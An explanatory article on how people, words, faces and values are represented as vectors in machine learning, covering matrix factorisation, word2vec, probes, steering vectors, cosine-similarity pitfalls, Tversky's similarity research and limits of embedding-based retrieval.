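# Vector-space representations of people and values in machine learning

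## How people, words and choices are turned into vectors

A vector-space representation is a list of numbers that a computer program uses to represent something, such as a word, a photograph of a face, a film, a person's taste, or the weight somebody gives to honesty over kindness. The program treats the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. It can then use arithmetic to calculate how close two people are in that space, or how well a film fits a viewer. In an example from Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Embeddings?*, the list for "dog" is close to the list for "puppy" and far from the list for "toast". Recommender systems, face recognition and language models all depend on such lists. Researchers disagree about what the lists capture when they represent a person or a value. That disagreement is hard to follow without understanding how the lists are made and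 compared, most of which requires only school arithmetic.

### From a weekend's viewing to a score

A hypothetical viewer, Ruth, pays for a film service. On Friday she watches a war film to the end because her brother told her to. On Saturday the phone rings six minutes into a comedy and she never goes back to it. On Sunday her small son watches the same cartoon three times on her account. The service logs the account number, titles, times, device and minutes played. It does not record what her brother said, the phone call, or that two people used the account.

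*How Personal Is Machine Learning Personalization?* (Greene and Shmueli, 2019) describes how services generally turn people into vectors. A service observes only what people do inside its application, which is a small part of what they might do. It loses more information when it converts those records into a table, and the table into points in a vector space. Greene and Shmueli grant that treating a person as a list of numbers can be useful, but they criticise what it hides.

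The table has one row for each account and one column for each title. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) puts Netflix's American catalogue at about 7,000 titles in October 2025. The company has hundreds of millions of members, so a table of that width covering all of them would have something like a trillion cells, nearly all empty. A filled cell might hold a star rating, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) calls explicit feedback. More often it holds implicit feedback, a record that the person watched, bought or browsed something, which engineers read as "probably likes the product". Somebody has to decide whether Ruth's six minutes of the comedy count as watching it. A simple table like this also doesn't record the order in which she watched things.

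Next the row becomes a short vector. *Personalizing Incremental Video Search with Hybrid Text and ID Embeddings* (Kanojiya, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple's TV search does this. The system keeps a limited number of each user's most recent plays, files episodes under their parent show, and counts a repeated title once, at its latest play. Ruth's three cartoons therefore count as one. Every title already has a vector, and the user's vector is the plain average of the remaining titles' vectors. If the war film is at (1, 0) and the cartoon at (0, 1), Ruth's account is at (0.5, 0.5), whichever was played first. Kanojiya and colleagues list the average's failure to account for time among the system's limitations, and they note that shared accounts in their data mix very different genres.

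In the last step, the system scores each title that might match what Ruth has typed. It measures how closely the direction of the title's vector matches hers, and a ranking program combines that measure with others such as popularity and matching text. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) similarly describes the field's basic strategy as predicting a score for every pair of user and item, then recommending the items with the highest scores.

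### Length, distance and angle

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it has. Suppose a service describes each member by the hours of drama and of comedy they watch in a week, each minus the average for all members. Ruth watches three more hours of drama and four more hours of comedy than average, so her vector is (3, 4). On squared paper, this is a point three squares to the right and four up from where the axes cross, or an arrow from there to that point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the arrow's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

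Another member, Omar, has the vector (4, 3). The distance between the two points is √((3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²), or about 1.41. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the two lengths, which gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. This is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

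| Ruth (3, 4) compared with | Dot product | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar (4, 3) | 24 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| Lena (6, 8) | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Ivo (4, −3) | 0 | 7.07 | 0 |
| Petra (−3, −4) | −25 | 10 | −1 |

Cosine similarity and distance can give different results about who resembles whom. Lena's figures are twice Ruth's, so cosine similarity treats the two women as identical, while by distance Ruth is much closer to Omar than to Lena. The engineer's choice of measure determines whether the amount of viewing matters or only the mix.

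Many systems avoid the conflict by dividing every vector by its length, so that all have length 1. The dot product then equals the cosine similarity, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, and all three measures rank neighbours in the same order. Ruth and Lena both become (0.6, 0.8), so their vectors no longer reflect the difference in how much they watch.

By the same calculation, Ruth's account, averaged to (0.5, 0.5), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both the war film and the cartoon. Its similarity with a third title at (1, 1), perhaps a family adventure, is 1, so the best match is a kind of film that neither mother nor son has watched. The calculation is the same with 300 dimensions, except that there are more terms to add.

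### Chosen measurements and learned numbers

Ruth's (3, 4) is a feature vector. Someone chose to measure hours of drama and hours of comedy, and each entry has a clear meaning. Koren and colleagues describe a laborious example, the Music Genome Project behind the radio service Pandora, in which a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes Netflix's established ranking program as using thousands of features that engineers designed by hand.

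An embedding is a vector whose entries are learned in training. The engineer chooses the number of entries, and an optimisation procedure sets their values to make some prediction accurate. Koren and colleagues give a range of 20 to 100 numbers for each film or viewer. They say that some may track an obvious property such as comedy versus drama, some a vaguer one such as quirkiness, and some nothing that a person could interpret.

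Greene and Shmueli treat "feature vector" and "user embedding" as synonyms, which is harmless when only the distances between vectors matter. The difference matters when someone asks what a particular number in the vector means. Derczynski (2016), in *Desiderata for Vector-Space Word Representations*, remarked that many computer scientists from other fields ask this first about embeddings, and that nobody had yet answered it well. He also wanted repeated runs on the same data to produce the same vectors, which training from a random start does not guarantee.

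The two kinds can be combined. One model described by Koren and colleagues uses attributes chosen by people, such as age group and postcode area, but learns a vector for each group and area during training. It then adds the vectors for a user's age group and postcode area to the user's own vector.

### A matrix factorisation by hand

Much of the present method dates from a contest that Netflix opened on 2 October 2006. Netflix published a large set of customers' film ratings and offered a million dollars to whoever could predict ratings to a set accuracy (*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, 2012). Until then, a common approach was to find people who liked the same films as a given customer and recommend what else those people liked. The contest moved the field towards models fitted to the whole table of ratings at once. Koren and colleagues, whose winning entries combined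 more than 100 sets of predictions, report that most of these came from variants of matrix factorisation.

A table with three viewers and three films is enough to show it. The stars are invented.

| | *Braveheart* | *Sense and Sensibility* | *The Lion King* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Omar | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Lena | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The task is to find two numbers for each viewer and two for each film, so that the dot product of a viewer and a film gives the rating. One set that works, unrelated to the viewing hours above, is Ruth (2, 1), Omar (1, 2) and Lena (1, 1) for the viewers, and *Braveheart* (2, 0), *Sense and Sensibility* (0, 2) and *The Lion King* (1, 2) for the films. For Omar and *The Lion King*, the dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which matches the table, as do the other seven known ratings. Ruth's rating of *The Lion King* is missing, and the model predicts 2 × 1 +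 1 × 2 = 4 stars.

In a table this small, any two-number vectors that reproduce the eight known ratings exactly will also predict 4 for the missing rating. But more than one set of vectors can do this. Swapping the two entries in all six vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, so the ratings don't determine which entry comes first. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, presents the usual interpretation as an assumption of the method. It assumes that each entry in a user's vector measures interest in some underlying factor, that the matching entry in an item's vector measures how much of that factor the item has, and that people with similar tastes get similar vectors. Researchers name the factors after the vectors have been computed. Koren and colleagues plotted films from the Netflix data on the first two factors and saw lowbrow comedy and horror at one end of an axis, with serious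 drama and strong female leads at the other.

Nobody guesses the numbers. Training starts from arbitrary values and shrinks the error, which is the known rating minus the predicted one. Suppose that at some early point Ruth's vector is (1, 1) and that of *Braveheart* is (2, 0). The prediction is 2, the true rating is 4, and the error is 2. The update rule adds to each vector a small multiple of the error times the other vector. With a multiple of 0.1:

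- Ruth moves from (1, 1) to (1, 1) + 0.1 × 2 × (2, 0) = (1.4, 1).
- *Braveheart* moves from (2, 0) to (2, 0) + 0.1 × 2 × (1, 1) = (2.2, 0.2).

The new prediction is 1.4 × 2.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.28, and the squared error has dropped from 4 to about 0.52. But changing the film's position also changes the predictions for other users. If Omar is at (1, 2), his predicted rating for *Braveheart* has gone from 2, which was correct, to 2.6. The program therefore goes through all the known ratings repeatedly until the total error stops falling. Ruth's final position depends on Omar's ratings as well as her own, because his ratings help determine the positions of the films she rated, which in turn help determine hers.

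In symbols, with r for a known rating, p for a viewer's vector and q for a film's, training minimises the sum over all known ratings of

(r − q·p)² + λ(‖q‖² + ‖p‖²)

where ‖p‖ is the length of p. The second term penalises long vectors. Without it, a viewer with three ratings and fifty free numbers could get a vector that fits the three perfectly and predicts the fourth badly. Engineers set the strength of the penalty, λ, by testing predictions on ratings they held back from training.

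Working systems first separate out effects that don't depend on the match between viewer and film. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer named Joe tends to give 0.3 less. These figures give a baseline of 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars, and the dot product accounts only for the difference between that and Joe's actual rating. The model therefore stores Joe's general severity as a separate number, outside his vector. Their fuller version also lets the viewer's vector change with time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later.

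A new customer has no ratings and so no useful vector, which is called the cold-start problem. Apple's system marks the personal scores as missing for people who have no history or have opted out. Some reward models for individual users use the same dot product to score a chatbot's possible answers by how much one person would like them.

### Words and faces

Word vectors rest on the idea that "a word is characterized by the company it keeps", which *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) traces to the linguists Harris and Firth in the 1950s. Word2vec, introduced at Google in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), made the idea practical. One version hides a word, averages the vectors of the four words before it and the four after, and predicts the hidden word from that average. Whenever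 the prediction is wrong, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right word more likely next time. Over many corrections, the vectors of words that appear in the same surroundings become more similar. The other version, skip-gram, predicts the neighbouring words from the word itself.

A follow-up paper by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, reduced the computation needed to train skip-gram. Their training method raises the dot product between the vectors of a word and a real neighbour, and lowers it for a few random words. From their one-billion-word news collection, the researchers dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times. They also thinned out very common words with a formula that would discard about 98.6 per cent of the occurrences of a word making up a twentieth of the text.

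The arithmetic here is close to that of the film table, though the method looks different. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with showing in 2014 that word2vec in effect factorises a table with words along both sides. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives a simple form of this result, in which each cell holds the frequency with which two words occur near each other, divided by the frequency expected if they were unrelated. The dot product of the two word vectors should approximate that value. Suppose two words each make up one in every thousand words of a text. Chance alone would pair them once in a million, so if the text pairs them twenty times in a million, the cell holds 20. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on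 a more exact version, in which the vectors keep only as many of the table's strongest patterns as they have dimensions.

Faces are turned into vectors by a more direct kind of training. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), also at Google, built a neural network that turns a tightly cropped photograph of a face into a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. They trained it on triplets of photographs: an anchor, another of the same person, and one of a stranger. The squared distance from the anchor to the same person should be smaller than the squared distance to the stranger by at least 0.2. If the two squared distances are 0.5 and 0.6, the gap is 0.1 too small and training adjusts the network slightly. If they are 0.5 and 0.9, the triplet causes no change. Most random triplets already meet the condition, so the program searched each batch for strangers whose vectors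 were close to the anchor's. The training set had between 100 and 200 million photographs of about 8 million people.

No one specifies which facial features the network should measure. Training requires it to give photographs of the same person similar vectors, whether taken in sunlight or in shadow, which pushes it to disregard the lighting. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, a program compares the squared distance between their vectors, which ranges from 0 to 4, with a threshold. In one set of difficult examples, a threshold of 1.1 classified every pair correctly. For vectors of length 1, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.45. On a standard collection of news photographs, the system was right 99.63 per cent of the time.

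The title vectors in Ruth's Apple-style average come from a similar procedure. Kanojiya and colleagues take two titles that one account chose within a set period, add a third at random, and train until the first two have a higher cosine similarity, by some margin, than a pair that includes the random title. They train once on descriptive text such as genre and cast and once on ID numbers alone, so a title can have two vectors, but the second exists only if enough people have already played the title.

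### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Word2vec gives each word a single fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money. A language model computes a new vector each time a word occurs. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a learned starting vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens around it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it exists only while the model is processing that text.

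Activations are now used in film recommendation. In Netflix's GenRec, which Li and colleagues tested on about a tenth of the company's traffic for four weeks, a program writes the member's history out as text for a language model. It includes details of long plays and thumbs-up, but leaves out very short plays, probably including Ruth's six minutes of comedy. It summarizes binges and either drops older history or reduces it to a brief note on the member's interests. Li and colleagues cut the text from about 5,000 tokens to about 1,700 with almost no loss in ranking quality. The model reads the text once, and the activation at a chosen position serves as the user vector. A final component combines that vector with a learned vector for each title to score everything in the catalogue. Training gives some viewing more weight, based on separate estimates of long-term satisfaction and on the company's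 own aims, such as its preferred mix of films and games.

A probe is a way to predict a property of an input from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique. To build a probe for whether a text is a complaint, a researcher runs texts labelled by people through the model and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on these activations, leaving the model unchanged. The classifier is usually a list of weights w and a constant b, chosen so that w·h + b is positive when the activation h comes from a complaint and negative when it does not. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, an activation of (3, 1) gives 2 and is classified as a complaint, while (1, 2) gives −1 and is not. The researcher tests the probe by measuring the share of new texts it classifies correctly. In the networks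 that the 2016 paper examined, simple probes separated the categories better at each deeper layer. Probes can also predict quantities. Karkada and colleagues recovered the numerical year from the vectors of words for historical years.

The weights w, scaled to length 1, give the direction along which an activation looks more and more like that of a complaint. Researchers can also get a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, which they mostly do when they want to change a model's behaviour. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives the steps for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model with 28 layers. The researchers collected pairs of responses to the same questions, one meant to be altruistic and one not. A second language model rated how altruistic each response was from 0 to 100, and they kept a pair only if the first response scored at least 50 and the second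 less than 50. They ran the responses back through Qwen, recorded the activations at every layer, and averaged them over each response. Then they subtracted the average for the selfish responses from the average for the altruistic ones. If the altruistic average were (2, 3) and the selfish average were (1, 1), the difference would be (1, 2).

That difference is the steering vector. While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer. The paper concentrates on layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret. Adding twice the vector to an activation of (0.5, 0.5) gives (2.5, 4.5), which the remaining layers then process. A negative multiple shifts the activations in the opposite direction. The vector includes any average difference between the two sets of responses, so if the altruistic ones also happened to be more polite, it would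 include some politeness as well as altruism.

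## What distance and direction are taken to mean

The subtraction used to compute an "altruism vector" can't guarantee that the vector represents altruism, and researchers make similar claims with five geometric terms. Each term has a testable meaning when a program carries out an operation whose result could be wrong, but otherwise it only describes a picture.

| Term | Claim | Operation that can back it |
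|---|---|---|
| Two vectors are near | The two things are similar | A search returns the nearest vectors |
| A direction | One attribute increases along it | A probe reads the attribute, or a steering vector changes it |
| A difference of two vectors | A relation between two things | Adding the difference to a third vector finds a fourth thing |
| A region | A category | A program checks which side of a boundary a vector is on |
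| A small angle between two preference vectors | Two people agree | Both vectors rank the same options in nearly the same order |

### The operations behind the terms

Nearness is the relation most firmly tied to what programs do, because search and recommendation programs mainly look for nearby vectors. The distances determine what a program returns, but people may still disagree that the results are similar. Derczynski asked only that similar concepts lie consistently close along some subset of the dimensions. A search applies a stricter test, because it adds up the differences along all of them.

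A direction stands for an attribute in a testable sense if a probe can read the attribute along it in new texts, or if adding it to a model's activations changes behaviour as predicted. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the second test can fail. The intervention may also change other behaviour, or it may work on one input but not on a similar one. Several different directions may also produce the same change, with no principled way to tell which one the model uses. The paper cites a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat-formatted text, but that did not carry over to web text in the same model.

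The best-known calculation with vector differences is king − man + woman, which should lead to "queen". Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, trace the idea to a 1973 proposal by Rumelhart and Abrahamson. If the step from man to king equals the step from woman to queen, the four points form a parallelogram. A program computes the sum and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with it, excluding the three input words. Much of the method's success depends on this exclusion. Varma (2019), in *Deconstructing Word Embedding Models*, reports Linzen's finding that accuracy drops to zero in 9 of the 15 categories of a standard Google test when the search may return those words. For plural nouns, picking the nearest neighbour of the third word, with no subtraction, gave 70 per cent accuracy, and the full calculation improved on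 this by only 10 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the differences between word vectors match how people see the relations between words. They had 665 people rate how alike the relations in two word pairs were, over more than 5,000 comparisons, and compared the ratings with the cosine between the two difference vectors. Agreement was best for pairs such as soldier and gun. There was none for synonyms, for opposites such as old and young, or for pairs such as fire and cold. The cosine fails for synonyms such as car and auto because what makes them synonyms is the short distance between their vectors, and the direction of the difference hardly matters.

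A region of the space is a category when a program tests whether vectors fall inside it. A probe divides the space into two such regions, and FaceNet's distance threshold defines a ball around each photograph's vector. These balls do not sort photographs neatly into people, because photograph A can match B and B can match C even when A does not match C. An outline drawn around a cluster of dots in a figure is not a category in this sense, because no program uses it to test membership.

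If two viewers' preference vectors point the same way, the dot product ranks any catalogue identically for both. At wider angles, how much they disagree depends on the catalogue. In the film table of the previous section, Ruth was at (2, 1) and Omar at (1, 2), which gives a cosine of 0.8 and an angle of about 37 degrees. If the differences between films were spread evenly over all directions, two viewers at that angle would disagree about 37/180 of all pairs of films, or roughly one pair in five. Yet the model gives Ruth 4 stars for *Braveheart* and 2 for *Sense and Sensibility*, and gives Omar the reverse. Two people can therefore disagree completely about the one choice they face even though their vectors have a high cosine. The same is true of vectors that represent values. Under the even-spread assumption, people whose vectors have a cosine of 0.95 would still disagree about roughly one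 pair in ten, and the angle doesn't show which pairs.

### Angles in thousands of dimensions

Intuitions from two dimensions are unreliable in spaces as large as those language models use. Two vectors with random directions have a cosine above 0.9 about one time in seven in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular.

If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second vector. That vector has length 1, so the squares of its 4,096 entries add up to 1, and since no axis is favored, each square averages 1/4,096. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of that, 1/64 or about 0.016. In general, the standard deviation is 1/√d for d dimensions, which also follows from an exact formula for random directions in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler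 and colleagues, 2026).

In 4,096 dimensions, even a cosine of 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, is more than six standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one in a billion pairs of random directions would reach it by chance. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. Any three lines through one point on a page include two that meet at 60 degrees or less, whereas ten thousand random directions in 4,096 dimensions will almost certainly all lie within six degrees of a right angle to one another. A model can therefore keep many more attributes nearly separate than it has dimensions. Distances also become uninformative, because random vectors of length 1 all lie about 1.41 apart, give or take 0.01.

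Learned vectors are not random, however, and even unrelated items can have a cosine well above zero. Suppose that every vector in a model is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. If two items are unrelated, so that their own parts are also at right angles, their vectors have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A researcher therefore needs to know the typical cosine between unrelated items in the same model before reporting 0.5 as a sign of similarity. Subtracting the average vector from each vector first removes the shared part.

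A flat plot cannot preserve all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. Four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions, where they form a tetrahedron, but not on a sheet of paper. In 4,096 dimensions, as many as 4,097 points can be equally far apart, so any flat picture of them shows differences in distance that don't exist. Two popular programs, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange dots on the page so that each stays close to its nearest neighbours in the original space, but they don't preserve most longer distances. The user chooses roughly how many neighbours count. Some settings break an even cloud into clumps that look like types of people, and others make two separate groups run together. Chen and colleagues used an older method, principal components, to flatten 300-dimensional difference vectors. The arrows for pairs such as farmer and tractor lined up almost perfectly,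 but many others showed no pattern. Because flattening loses information, they collected their ratings instead of relying on the picture.

### Similarity as people judge it

Psychologists doubted that "near means similar" long before anyone trained a word vector. A distance must be symmetric (the same from a to b as from b to a) and satisfy the triangle inequality (going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b). In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) tested whether people's similarity judgements follow these rules.

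Tversky drew up 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. When asked which sentence they preferred, 66 of 69 Israeli students chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. In all 21 pairs, the majority put the less prominent country first. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with each group seeing the countries in the opposite order. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first, and a difference this consistent would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A recognition task that did not mention similarity showed the same asymmetry. Students saw two letters, one of them a standard they knew in advance, for about a thousandth of a second each and pressed a key to show whether they were identical. They wrongly pressed "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the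 standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

Tversky's alternative replaces points with sets of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

θ·f(shared features) − α·f(features only a has) − β·f(features only b has)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is and the Greek letters are weights. People asked how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so α exceeds β. Suppose that China has ten equally prominent features and North Korea five, that they share four, and that the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is 4 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 2.3, while China's to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the question is how similar the two are to each other, α equals β and the asymmetry disappears.

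He argued against the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. *Networks of Emotion Concepts* reports the same pattern in ratings. Its participants rated "love" as very similar to both "missing" and "forgiving", but rated those two as very dissimilar from each other. Chen and colleagues tested whether the pattern also holds for relations, using twelve such triads of word pairs. Nurse and patient are like mother and baby, and mother and baby are like frog and tadpole, but nurse and patient are not like frog and tadpole. Ratings of how good each analogy was, on a 7-point scale, averaged 5.44 for the first kind of comparison, 5.43 for the second and 2.99 for the third. Scores from word2vec and GloVe, another set of word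 vectors, did not differ significantly between the three kinds.

These triads are stronger evidence against the vectors that Chen and colleagues tested than against vectors in general. Vectors can represent the example. If Jamaica is at (1, 0), Cuba at (1, 1) and Russia at (0, 1), Cuba has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, while Jamaica and Russia have a cosine of 0 with each other. The triangle inequality becomes restrictive when the first two similarities are very high. If both cosines are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. Tversky conceded that such examples don't strictly refute the inequality.

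Asymmetry is harder to explain away, because a cosine is the same in both orders and no conversion can turn it into two different ratings. Asymmetry also appears in judgements of relations. Chen and colleagues had people rate 500 comparisons in both orders, with about 50 ratings for each. Order made a statistically significant difference in 77 of them, where chance would produce about 25. People rated the similarity between "hairdresser is to comb" and "pitcher is to baseball" at 6.10 when the hairdresser came first and at 4.84 when the pitcher did. They may have thought of handling an object in the first case and of a role in a sport in the second. Order made no detectable difference in the other 423 comparisons, and Tversky thought that symmetry holds in many settings and remains a "useful approximation" in many more.

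Judgements of similarity also depend on the alternatives offered. In another of Tversky's studies, described in *Quantum probability theory as a common framework for reasoning and similarity*, people chose the country most similar to Austria. Offered Sweden, Poland and Hungary, they favoured Sweden. Offered Sweden, Norway and Hungary, they favoured Hungary, presumably because the list now suggested a different way of grouping Europe. Fixed distances from Austria to Sweden and Hungary cannot produce both choices. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, reproduced this kind of shift in two preregistered studies.

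Defenders of geometry reply that a model can keep the vectors and change the measure. The dot product, for instance, breaks the rule of distance that nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself. In the earlier table of viewing hours, Ruth's dot product with Lena was 50, but with herself only 25. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is the given word and one for when it is a neighbour. Combining the first vector of "leopard" with the second of "tiger" can therefore give a different score from combining the first of "tiger" with the second of "leopard". Turning scores into probabilities can also make the two directions differ. If leopard and tiger score 4 with each other, and leopard's other associations add up to 4 while tiger's add up to 12, then "leopard" leads to "tiger" half the time, but "tiger" leads to "leopard" only a quarter of the time.

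Pothos, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2015), in *Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model*, go further and replace each concept's point with a line, a plane or a larger flat subspace. A vector stands for the person's state of mind. To compare two concepts, the model projects that vector onto the first and then projects the result onto the second. The similarity is the squared length of the final projection, which can change if the order is reversed. The other countries on offer enter as earlier projections. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, a paper on perception, notes that asymmetries have turned up repeatedly for colours, faces and objects, and calls the usual repairs to point models "arguably ad hoc". A program that measures the similarity of two people as the cosine between their vectors uses none of these repairs.

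### When training leaves the cosine open

Even if human judgements were perfectly symmetric and unaffected by context, the cosine could still fail for a mathematical reason. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines factorised models of the kind worked by hand in the previous section. Training such a model to predict scores may not determine the angle between two items.

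When predicted scores are dot products, the cosine between two items can change while every score stays the same. Two items at (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, and a user at (2, 1) gets a predicted score of 3 for the first and 2 for the second. Multiplying the second coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the second coordinate of every user by 3 moves the items to (1, 3) and (1, 0) and the user to (2, 1/3). The scores are still 2 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2, and the scores for all other users and items are also unchanged. The cosine between the two items, however, drops to 1/√10, or 0.32. With a factor c in place of 3, it is 1/√(1 + c²), so a suitable c produces any value between 0 and 1.

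The same operation changes how similar two people look. In the film table, it moves Ruth to (2, 1/3) and Omar to (1, 2/3), which raises their cosine similarity from 0.80 to 0.91, even though the star ratings the model predicts for each of them stay the same.

Whether a system has this freedom depends on what its engineers penalise in training. One common choice is to penalise the size of the products, which are the predicted scores. Stretching items and shrinking users doesn't change the products, so training doesn't favour one version over another. Steck and colleagues found that when such a model has as many dimensions as there are items, one permissible stretch makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, so every item is similar only to itself. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, because they knew of no good measure of similarity in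 real data. Three stretches of one 50-dimensional model produced very different similarities between items.

The penalty in the previous section, λ(‖q‖² + ‖p‖²), removes the freedom to rescale because it depends on the lengths of the users' and items' vectors separately. In the film table, the squares of the second coordinates add up to 6 for the viewers and 8 for the films. Multiplying the films' second coordinates by c and dividing the viewers' by c changes the total from 14 to 8c² + 6/c². This total is nearly 73 at c = 3 and smallest at about c = 0.93, so training settles on one scale and the cosine becomes unique. Steck and colleagues left open whether this cosine is also the best measure of similarity, and nothing in the argument suggests that the scale produced by the penalty reflects viewers' tastes.

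A second remedy is to train on the cosine itself. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the Netflix result but attributes it to the training rather than to cosine similarity. He argues that if training keeps every item's vector at length 1, a stretch is ruled out because it would change those lengths. Dividing by length after training doesn't help, because it leaves the cosines unchanged. For example, (1, 3) becomes (0.32, 0.95), and its cosine with (1, 0) is still 0.32.

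His proof does not cover a special case. Items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0, and multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps both at length 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5. A large and varied catalogue rules out such coincidences, so the practical advice is still sound. FaceNet's face vectors and Apple's title vectors come from training of this kind, and the Netflix objection does not apply to them.

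A third remedy is to compare two items by the scores the model predicts for them across all users, instead of by their vectors, since no stretch changes those scores.

### How many answers a fixed number of dimensions can hold

Even when the cosine is well defined, the vectors may have too few dimensions for it to work. A search program stores one vector for each document, turns a question into another vector and returns the k documents with the highest scores. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions the vectors need for the program to return every possible set of k documents as the correct answer to some question.

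The proof requires every correct document to score at least 2γ higher than every incorrect one. Two questions with different answers must then have vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ centered on these vectors therefore don't overlap, and they must all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them fit, which is 11^d when γ = 0.1. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs, which is more than 11³ = 1,331 and less than 11⁴ = 14,641, so being able to return any pair takes at least 4 dimensions. Being able to return any set of 1,000 documents takes at least 3,296 dimensions for a collection of a million and at least 7,137 for ten billion. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

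Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles, each listing what an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing and has two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct people among their first 100 results. On a version with only 46 profiles, the best of these models found fewer than 60 per cent of the correct people in their first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that was given all 46 profiles and all the questions at once, answered every question correctly. A traditional keyword search was close to perfect on the full test, but its score on the small version dropped by 89 per cent when the researchers replaced the words in the profiles with synonyms.

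The numbers don't support the claim in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) that the theorem explains these failures. Weller and colleagues themselves found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 profiles if a computer can choose the vectors freely. Bangachev and colleagues point to an older theorem showing that, if any margin is acceptable, however small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for every set of k documents, or five dimensions for every pair, regardless of the total number of documents.

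Bangachev and colleagues also explain a curve in the earlier paper. Weller and colleagues had optimised free vectors until they could no longer return every pair, and extrapolated that even 4,096 dimensions would be too few at about 250 million documents. Bangachev and colleagues got a similar curve with the same training formula, but with another standard formula, they needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. When margins are tiny, rounding or a slightly different photograph can change which documents are returned. For the largest margin possible, Bangachev and colleagues proved that the necessary number of dimensions grows in proportion to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of documents and k is the number of correct documents per question. For pairs, going from a million documents to a trillion only about doubles the necessary number of dimensions. The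 number of dimensions still limits what can be retrieved, especially for questions with very many correct answers.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, published in October 2026, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues trace the difficulty to training, which fails to find good positions that exist in these spaces. They kept the document vectors of existing models fixed and computed, for each question, a vector that retrieves its answers as well as possible. Over 20 collections, these vectors found at least 95 per cent of the correct documents in nearly every case. The main exception was a collection whose questions typically have more than 500 correct answers. The networks that turn questions into vectors rarely found more than half of the correct documents and often found less than a quarter. After extra training, one of these networks answered every practice question on LIMIT perfectly but found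 only 6.8 per cent of the correct people for new questions. They also constructed an artificial task that a small network can solve perfectly, but that a broad class of training methods could learn only in an exponentially large number of steps.

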